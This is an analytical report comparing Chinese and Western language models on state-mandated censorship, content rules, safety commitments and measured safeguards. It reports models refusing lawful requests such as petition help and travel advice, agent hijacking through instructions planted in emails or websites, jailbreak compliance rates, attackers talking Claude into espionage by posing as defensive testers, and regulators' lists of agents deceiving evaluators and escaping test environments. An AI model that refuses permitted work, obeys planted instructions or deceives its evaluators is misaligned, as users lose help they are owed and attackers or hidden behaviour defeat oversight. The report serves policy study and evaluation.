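China's Interim Measures for generative AI, the August 2023 rules behind its filing system, also govern what models may say. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote Article 4, which requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", a Communist Party list of twelve values that includes patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. Article 4 also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The internet regulator also checks services after launch. It ran a campaign in 2025 and reported that the security company 360, among others, had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

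The Measures don't explain how a developer can show that its model upholds these values. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for this. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the many organisations that helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, according to a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Eight count as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which Western developers restrict too. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as privacy, trade secrets and unreliable medical information.

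The standard describes three tests of a model's answers, each with its own bank of questions:

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Questions an assessor draws | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers in general | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

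The last bank must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions drawn from it, so one that avoided all Chinese politics would probably fail. The safest way to pass is to answer such questions in line with the official position. As developers get better at passing, slanted answers will probably replace some of the refusals, and a study that counts only refusals would miss the change.

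The 90% test applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to a model with no political training. It has to change the model itself, and anyone who later downloads the weights gets that change too.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, although its stated purpose includes supporting the filing required for services offered to the public. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter requirements are enforceable, given the pace at which Chinese companies compete and release new models.

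### Political pressure on Western models

The US government also has views on what models should say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Five months later Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out two principles for language models that agencies buy. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

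Agencies must put these principles into new contracts, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They may also ask what the developer's filters block, which system prompts it uses, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. An agency could use that last question to find out what Alibaba did to pass the Chinese tests. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own purchases.

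The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. It covers only what the federal government buys, exempts national security systems, and does not require contract terms for models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence. Vought's memo contains no question banks or pass marks, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. An American developer can ignore the order and still serve the public, which a Chinese developer cannot do with the Interim Measures. But developers may prefer to train one model for all customers, in which case a rule for federal buyers could affect what everyone else reads. The neutrality principle is also vague enough for an administration to use against answers it dislikes.

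Western companies also restrict political answers, even without a government order. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about that year's elections. A fair comparison therefore has to cover how often each side's models refuse and on which topics.

### Refusals

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

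Pan and Xu included 30 questions on subjects that people in China can discuss fairly openly, and the Chinese and American models differed much less on these. General caution or weaker technology should have affected these questions too, so neither can account for most of the gap in refusals. The models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

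Three of the four Chinese models in that study date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones: Doubao from ByteDance, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek model. Their American group consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics, such as organising a petition, and made three versions of each. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. These are the shares that the models refused in English:

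| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the petition was set in a Chinese city, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Each model received the same request in all three settings, so its general caution can't explain the difference. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China.

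Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. Research on Chinese internet censorship has found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but act quickly against anything that could bring people together, even in support of the government. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
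| Organise other people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The models also refused to help with a rally in favour of the government, so they had not simply learned to suppress dissent. But they refused 42% of requests that merely criticised the government, more than one would expect from research on censors. They could tell criticism from attempts to mobilise people. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four models correctly labelled plain criticism 95% of the time as harmless to public order, meaning that it didn't mobilise anyone. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. Perhaps developers make their models refuse broadly because an unwanted answer can get the developer into trouble with the regulator, while an unnecessary refusal usually can't. The standard's limit on refusals should discourage this, but the questions it requires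 models to answer are about China's institutions and history, so it doesn't cover help with a petition.

Chinese models clearly refuse more requests about China, but the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general is much weaker, and depends on which models one compares and what one asks them. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But assigning the eight models to two groups at random produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

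### Omission and slant

When Liu and colleagues repeated the petition experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models often deflected political requests instead of refusing outright, for example by recommending official channels. They deflected 23% of these requests, compared with 2% in English. As a result, the difference in refusals between requests set in China and requests set abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20, slightly less than the 23 points for American models in English. The gap widens if deflections also count as failures to help, though it remains smaller than in English. Counting only explicit refusals could therefore make Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, seem no more sensitive about China than American ones. The Chinese-language results are preliminary because two AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody has yet resolved their disagreements.

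On sensitive subjects, DeepSeek's R1 model rarely refuses to answer, but it skips its usual written reasoning and gives a set statement, as Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted*. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that drew a set statement or a refusal from R1 and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 gave set statements in response to 97.3% of these prompts and refused the other 2.7%.

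These prompts can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the ones it censored. A better measure comes from a second test, in which Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. It censored the smallest share, two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign of 1958 that led to a famine. The topics came from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, so the results are weak evidence of how often R1 censors ordinary political questions.

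*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports few outright refusals by DeepSeek. This is compatible with *R1dacted*, despite the apparent conflict, if refusals are distinguished from slanted answers. *Information Suppression* also describes a subtler omission, in which R1 mentions a sensitive point in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer.

Pan and Xu checked for false answers as well as missing ones. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. Some answers questioned the premise, others left out the main point, and others contained made-up claims. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. It may be impossible to tell whether the model gave this answer because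 its developer wanted to hide information about Liu or because the training data contained too little about him.

By this measure, DeepSeek was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, BaiChuan and ChatGLM about 8%, and OpenAI's models 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because it refused 60% of the questions. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely wrong (8.3 out of 39.8). The same calculation gives about 9% for ChatGLM, which refused far less often.

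Western models also commonly leave things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to each developer's home audience. A model usually either refused to answer or omitted information, and seldom did both. CAISI has reported that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese state narratives more than American models do.

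### Judgement, and the language of the question

Fewer of these studies deal with what models praise or condemn. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared how favourably models from several regions described well-known political figures. Models from different regions made different moral assessments, as did the same model in different languages. Chinese models meant mainly for domestic users also differed from those meant for users abroad, which counts against the idea that every Chinese developer builds in the same values.

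The study's title claims more than its method can show. A model may describe a dissident coldly because of its developer's views, the text it was trained on, or a rule about what it may publish. The study is good evidence that the differences exist, but weaker evidence that they come from the developer's ideology. It also doesn't show how these models would judge a lie to a friend or a broken promise.

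A model can judge China differently depending on the language of the question, even if no Chinese company helped make the model. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. A user in Toronto may therefore get a friendlier answer about the Communist Party from GPT-4o when asking in Chinese than when asking in English.

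The sources that AI systems cite also change with the language of the prompt. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), a study of seven AI systems, found that they cited Chinese state-controlled outlets 2.5 times as often for Mandarin prompts as for English ones. Russian prompts showed the same pattern, with Russian state media cited 5.3 times as often. An AI system that looks for pages in the user's language will find what media in that language have published, regardless of its developer's opinion of those media.

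Language also seems to affect judgements that have little to do with governments. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT in Chinese and English. GPT put more weight on a person's ties to other people and on the context of a problem in Chinese, and more on the individual and on separate parts in English. Baidu's Ernie shifted in the same direction, which one would not expect if each model had simply taken on its developer's culture.

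Refusals about Chinese politics vary more with the developer than with the language of the prompt. Favourable answers about Beijing also vary with the language, and some general cultural leanings apparently do too.

### Advice in ordinary dilemmas

None of the censorship studies asked the models about sick fathers and job offers. Lu, Song and Zhang come closest, because they also looked at practical recommendations. GPT was more likely to recommend advertisements that appealed to ties with other people when it was asked in Chinese. If the same holds for personal advice, a user who writes in Chinese might more often get advice to stay near his father from both American and Chinese models. This is a guess and would need its own experiment.

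A good experiment would put the same dilemmas to several models from each country, in both languages, many times. With only one model from each country, researchers could easily mistake a company's house style for a national value. Testing several would also let them compare the variation within each country with the difference between the two.

Some evidence suggests that political caution can also lead models to refuse ordinary requests. Liu and colleagues included 12 requests without political content. The Chinese models refused to help organise people for these activities 8 percentage points more often than they refused comparable requests that involved no organising. The American models showed no difference. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. These refusals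 do not show that the advice would have reflected different values.

The written rules give some reason to expect Chinese and Western models to agree on everyday matters. The Chinese standard treats discrimination by sex, age, belief or health, defamation, invasions of privacy and harm to people's physical or mental health as risks, and most Western developers have similar rules. Models could still disagree about many particular cases. For example, two models that both advise against harming people's mental health could give different answers on whether a daughter should obey her parents.

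Chinese and Western models also both refuse many dangerous requests. Naseh and colleagues found that an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, censored around 83% of an earlier set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of the prompts were requests for harmful help that happened to involve China. Counting all of R1's refusals on that set as political censorship would have badly overstated the difference between the models.

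### Where the differences enter

A developer can introduce a political difference through the data, post-training, or the software that surrounds the finished model. The data may introduce one even if the developer had no political aim in choosing it. Chinese state media produce a great deal of text, and decades of censorship have removed much of what would have contradicted it. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes in its summary of the *Nature* study how state control of the media can become embedded in what a model learns, especially in the languages of the countries concerned. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A developer in California who wants a model to speak Uyghur therefore has to use a lot of official text, filter it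 out and have little left, or pay people to write more.

This route reaches every developer that uses the open web. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship in every model evaluated. At that accuracy, the classifier can easily misjudge single answers, but the general result agrees with the *Nature* study.

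Post-training can have a much stronger effect. DeepSeek built both R1 and the V3 chat model on the same base model, yet V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The gap is partly an artefact, because Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that R1 censored, and any other model would have censored fewer of them. Even so, it is hard to see how training data that both models share could produce so large a difference, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

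It also takes remarkably little post-training to produce this behaviour. Naseh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,000 examples for teaching it to reason. They added R1's set statements about Taiwan to the examples, and then asked the trained model 200 other questions about Taiwan:

- With 10 added examples, the model censored 82% of its answers.
- With 30 added examples, it censored 95.5%.
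- With 10 examples that all contained the same plain refusal, it censored 98.5%.

The model's scores in mathematics and science barely fell. But as the researchers added more examples, the model also censored other sensitive subjects more and skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary scientific questions. A developer that wants a model to avoid one subject may unintentionally make it worse at others. This may explain some of the odder refusals, such as the one about the Great Wall.

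Finally, the company that runs the model can check what goes in and out. Alibaba's service sometimes blocks a request to Qwen and returns an error message about content inspection. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes suggests a change of subject and then deletes the whole conversation. Their results don't include deleted conversations, because they used programming interfaces rather than the apps that most people use. Their figures may therefore understate what ordinary Chinese users experience.

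### Downloaded and retrained models

Someone who downloads a model gets whatever its developer put into the weights, but not the developer's filters. A company in Virginia that runs Qwen on its own machines won't receive Alibaba's error messages, but it may still receive slanted answers. R1 gave its set statements on private computers too. Naseh and colleagues believe this was the first time a developer built this kind of censorship into a model for download. The standard tests unfiltered answers, which makes such cases more likely, at least where a company publishes the same weights it uses for its Chinese service.

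How much a downloaded copy of R1 censors depends on the language of the prompt. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek probably did less of the relevant training in Farsi. An Iranian user might find R1 fairly open on a subject where a Chinese or English speaker gets a slogan. A company that tests a model only in English therefore can't assume the results hold for customers who use other languages.

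Retraining can remove the refusals. The American search company Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It published the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 prompts to the new model and found no set statements or refusals, and the model had kept its general abilities.

R1-1776's answers were not necessarily better informed than the original R1's. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer the same questions, and had two OpenAI models judge which answers were more accurate. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 higher in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one case R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests. The researchers had an interest in this result, because they were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method,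 and AI judges make mistakes about obscure dissidents. The result is still plausible, because R1 had evidently already learned much of the information, and retraining of this kind trains a model to answer but adds only those missing facts that the retraining data contain.

Censorship can also disappear when a developer trains a model to do something else. The six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts that R1 had censored. A later paper, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. Naseh and colleagues' figures show that this can happen, as in the Taiwan experiment, but that it hardly happened in DeepSeek's six models.

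How far a company can change a downloaded model therefore depends on which of the four things it wants to change. Refusals are easy to find and apparently easy to remove. Slant is harder to change, because the company has to know what a fair answer would contain. To change the model's moral judgements or everyday advice, the company first has to decide what they should be, and Perplexity's 300 subjects would be little help in deciding.

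### Do chip controls play any part?

Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard depends on which chips a developer uses. Chinese control of online content is also older than the American chip controls. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* lists the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and provisions on online content from 2020 as part of the legal framework for AI censorship. Beijing would probably have regulated chatbots in much the same way even if Chinese companies could have bought every chip Nvidia makes.

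The timing of one model's release also points towards the content rules. ChatGLM, released after the chip controls of October 2022 but before the Interim Measures took effect, refused 10% of Pan and Xu's questions, while the Chinese models released later refused 32% to 60%. The chip controls applied to all of these models, so they can't easily explain the increase. However, ChatGLM was developed at a university, and its makers may have been less cautious. Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive and say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

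Chip controls could still have an indirect effect, most obviously through access to American models. A Chinese developer that can no longer train on Claude's answers might lose some of Claude's judgements along with its programming skill. But American developers decided for their own reasons to refuse Chinese customers, and the alleged copying of 2026 suggests that Chinese companies still got plenty of answers. DeepSeek's six smaller models also give some reason to doubt that much would be lost. If 800,000 examples from R1 passed on almost none of its political habits, a set of programming answers from Claude probably passes on few of Claude's.

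Export controls are even less likely to cause these differences through training data. Chip controls do not prevent Chinese developers from collecting foreign web pages. Under the Chinese standard, however, developers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which would presumably exclude a Chinese-language news site run by exiles. Developers that use foreign data must also combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, although the standard gives no proportion. If Chinese and Western training data are diverging, China's data rules are a more plausible cause than US export controls. Outsiders can't easily check whether the data are diverging, because developers in both countries rarely publish them.

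A shortage of chips might also lead a developer to save on post-training and settle for crude refusals. This is unlikely to explain the censorship itself, because 10 to 30 examples were enough to produce it in the Taiwan experiment. A more careful model that helps with a petition about rubbish collection and declines only what the law forbids would take more work, but most of that work is writing rules and judging answers, which requires people more than chips.

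The best argument for an indirect effect is that Chinese developers with many foreign customers have a commercial reason to avoid answers that sound like official statements. Without those customers, they would have less reason to train for anyone except users and regulators at home. Buyl and colleagues found a division between Chinese models for home and for abroad, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Chip controls could contribute to the loss of foreign customers by leaving a developer with too little computing power to serve them, though open weights soften this effect. A ban on Chinese models in American products would remove customers much more directly.

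## Differences in safety practice and safeguards

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen may still help someone break into a bank. Developers train models to refuse political questions in much the same way as they train them to refuse harmful requests, but they decide on each separately, and China's content rules mostly concern what the public reads.

Comparisons of Chinese and Western safety practice often mix evidence from developers' promises, laws, publications and test results. These need separate comparisons, which don't all favour the same side. A developer can fail to run the tests it promised, or leave the results unpublished. It can also obey every applicable law and still release a model that complies with attackers' requests.

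### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published at least a draft framework by about the deadline, but Zhipu (Z.ai), the only Chinese company among the 16, had not.

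In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. The commitments do not set a level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

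The clearest difference between Chinese and Western developers was the conditional promise to stop, and that difference has since narrowed. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition may seldom hold, since several American developers release similarly capable models within weeks of each other. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more information than the Chinese commitments do but don't oblige it to stop.

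In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, and calls for suspending the development or deployment of any model that crosses a red line. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and loss of control.

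The laboratory also tested recent models from several countries against these lines. It reported that none had crossed a red line and most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. Chinese researchers can evidently write and apply such a framework, but the laboratory does not control what DeepSeek or Moonshot releases, and neither company appears to have committed to following the framework.

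### What the law requires

China relies more than the United States on rules that apply before release. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, contrasts China's filing requirements with an American approach that depends on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm has occurred. But the tests required for filing mostly cover political content, discrimination and privacy. China has mainly issued guidance on the dangers that Western frameworks emphasise, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of control over an agent.

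The main guidance document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the first version, from September 2024, as "non-binding yet helpful". Version 2.0, from September 2025, kept the structure of the first but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and what to do about them.

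The framework matters even though it has no legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. A Chinese company that needs the regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to read its advice closely.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that the risks it lists include agents obtaining resources or permissions on their own, deceiving evaluators, concealing capabilities and exploiting weaknesses in isolated test environments. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, said that models escaping their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Separate guidance from May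 tells developers to keep agents within authorised boundaries and block abnormal behaviour. Agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and product recalls.

Western law on these dangers is more specific, though it varies by place. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. At the federal level, the June 2026 scheme for showing models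 to the government before release is voluntary.

Efficient Chinese models may fall below these thresholds. DeepSeek needed roughly 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro, as estimated earlier from its size and training text. This is 3% below the European threshold and about a tenth of the Californian one. The estimate leaves out post-training, which counts towards the European total and could push V4-Pro over that threshold. Z.ai also fell below California's $500 million revenue threshold in 2025, when it earned $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A company like Alibaba earns far more than $500 million, so it could escape the law only by staying below the compute threshold.

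China therefore checks models more strictly before release, but mainly for content, while Europe and California impose stronger duties on severe risks. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts scores each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The December 2025 edition gave these overall grades:

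| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

All three Chinese companies did worse than the top three Western ones (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), but about as well as xAI and Meta.

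The Index favours companies that publish a lot in English. Its experts work mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and several of its categories reward disclosure itself. A company that tested its models thoroughly but told only the Cyberspace Administration would score badly. In an earlier edition, the Institute acknowledged that Chinese companies have less of a tradition of publishing their own safety rules, partly because the state regulates them more. The grades are decent evidence of how much outsiders can learn about a company's safety practices, but weaker evidence of the practices themselves.

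Still, outsiders often can't find out much. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. But for its next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai published scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and had outside security partners evaluate the model before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

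In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and reported that its separate risk-control system raised it considerably. Downloaded copies of R1 lack that system, so a poor safety result for one of them would not contradict DeepSeek's claim about its own service.

Concordia AI's 2025 review of AI safety in China found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had more than doubled within a year. Much of this work comes from universities and state-backed laboratories, so foreign readers who look only for companies' safety frameworks will miss it. However, a good paper from Fudan University doesn't show that a company such as Moonshot has applied its findings.

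### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

Testing models directly makes it possible to compare their safeguards even when their rules are unpublished. CAISI published its first large comparison in September 2025, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

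DeepSeek's models also did badly when an attacker targeted an agent instead of asking for help directly. In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website. An agent asked to summarise a message might then send its user's password to the attacker. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the testers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

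CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. That result concerns the content of the models' answers and doesn't measure whether a company's agent will give away passwords.

Later results for Z.ai were much better. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

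GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would have counted against GLM-5.2 as much as a useful one.

The model also accepted all ten tasks in which it had to develop a working exploit, meaning code that uses a software vulnerability to attack a system. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose. The results for later models are similar:

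| Model and tester | Openly malicious requests | Offensive cyber tasks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (CAISI, 2025) | complied with 94% under a common jailbreak | – | followed them 12 times as often as American models |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | refused most, even under jailbreaks | refused none of 10 | never followed them in public attacks |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | – | safeguards did not prevent attempts | – |
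| GLM-5.3 (Irregular, October 2026) | – | refused none of 13 scenarios | – |

Companies that hire people to attack their own networks also need exploits, so it is not always a failure when a model agrees to write them. American developers face the same dilemma, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work. Registration lets a developer help security teams while turning away unknown customers, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

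### How capable the models are at cyberattacks

Weak safeguards matter more in a model that can carry out an attack. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, between its launch and the release of its weights. One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

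The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven.

K3's success rate is a rough figure because it is based on only ten attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The average step and the ExploitBench results are better evidence that K3 was well behind. But even a 10% success rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,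 whereas someone in a real company might notice the first attempt.

The testers ran the American models without their system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. An ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would not get the same performance, so the comparison with K3 overstates how much more help a criminal could get from the American models.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, came closer to the American models. In September Anthropic reported that the model produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article also says that Anthropic could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards fairly easily.

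The security company Irregular, however, found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Building one exploit is a narrower task than finding a way through a whole network, so both results could be right.

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. If these estimates are right, anyone can download a model with a given level of cyber capability within about half a year of a closed model first reaching it, often without the closed model's safeguards.

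### Releasing the weights

Z.ai took an unusual precaution with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. This suggests that at least some Chinese developers take cyber risks into account, and that a company without a well-known safety framework may still delay a release.

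Two weeks is a short delay, though, and Irregular still saw no refusals when it tested the checkpoint that Z.ai officially released. Z.ai may have decided that refusals weren't worth much in a model that anyone can alter. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee estimate that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Training an open-weight model to behave well therefore mainly protects against casual misuse, and against accidents in companies that run it unaltered.

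UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or withdraw the model. The same would be true of an American developer that published an equally capable model.

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The group had convinced Claude that this was defensive testing, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude's safeguards failed to stop the attack, but Anthropic could monitor its own service and cut off the accounts.

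The House committees describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks a year later, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model on private machines, DeepSeek had no way to notice. The committees chose this example because they want to restrict Chinese models, but their point about monitoring doesn't depend on it.

### Agents that deceive or ignore instructions

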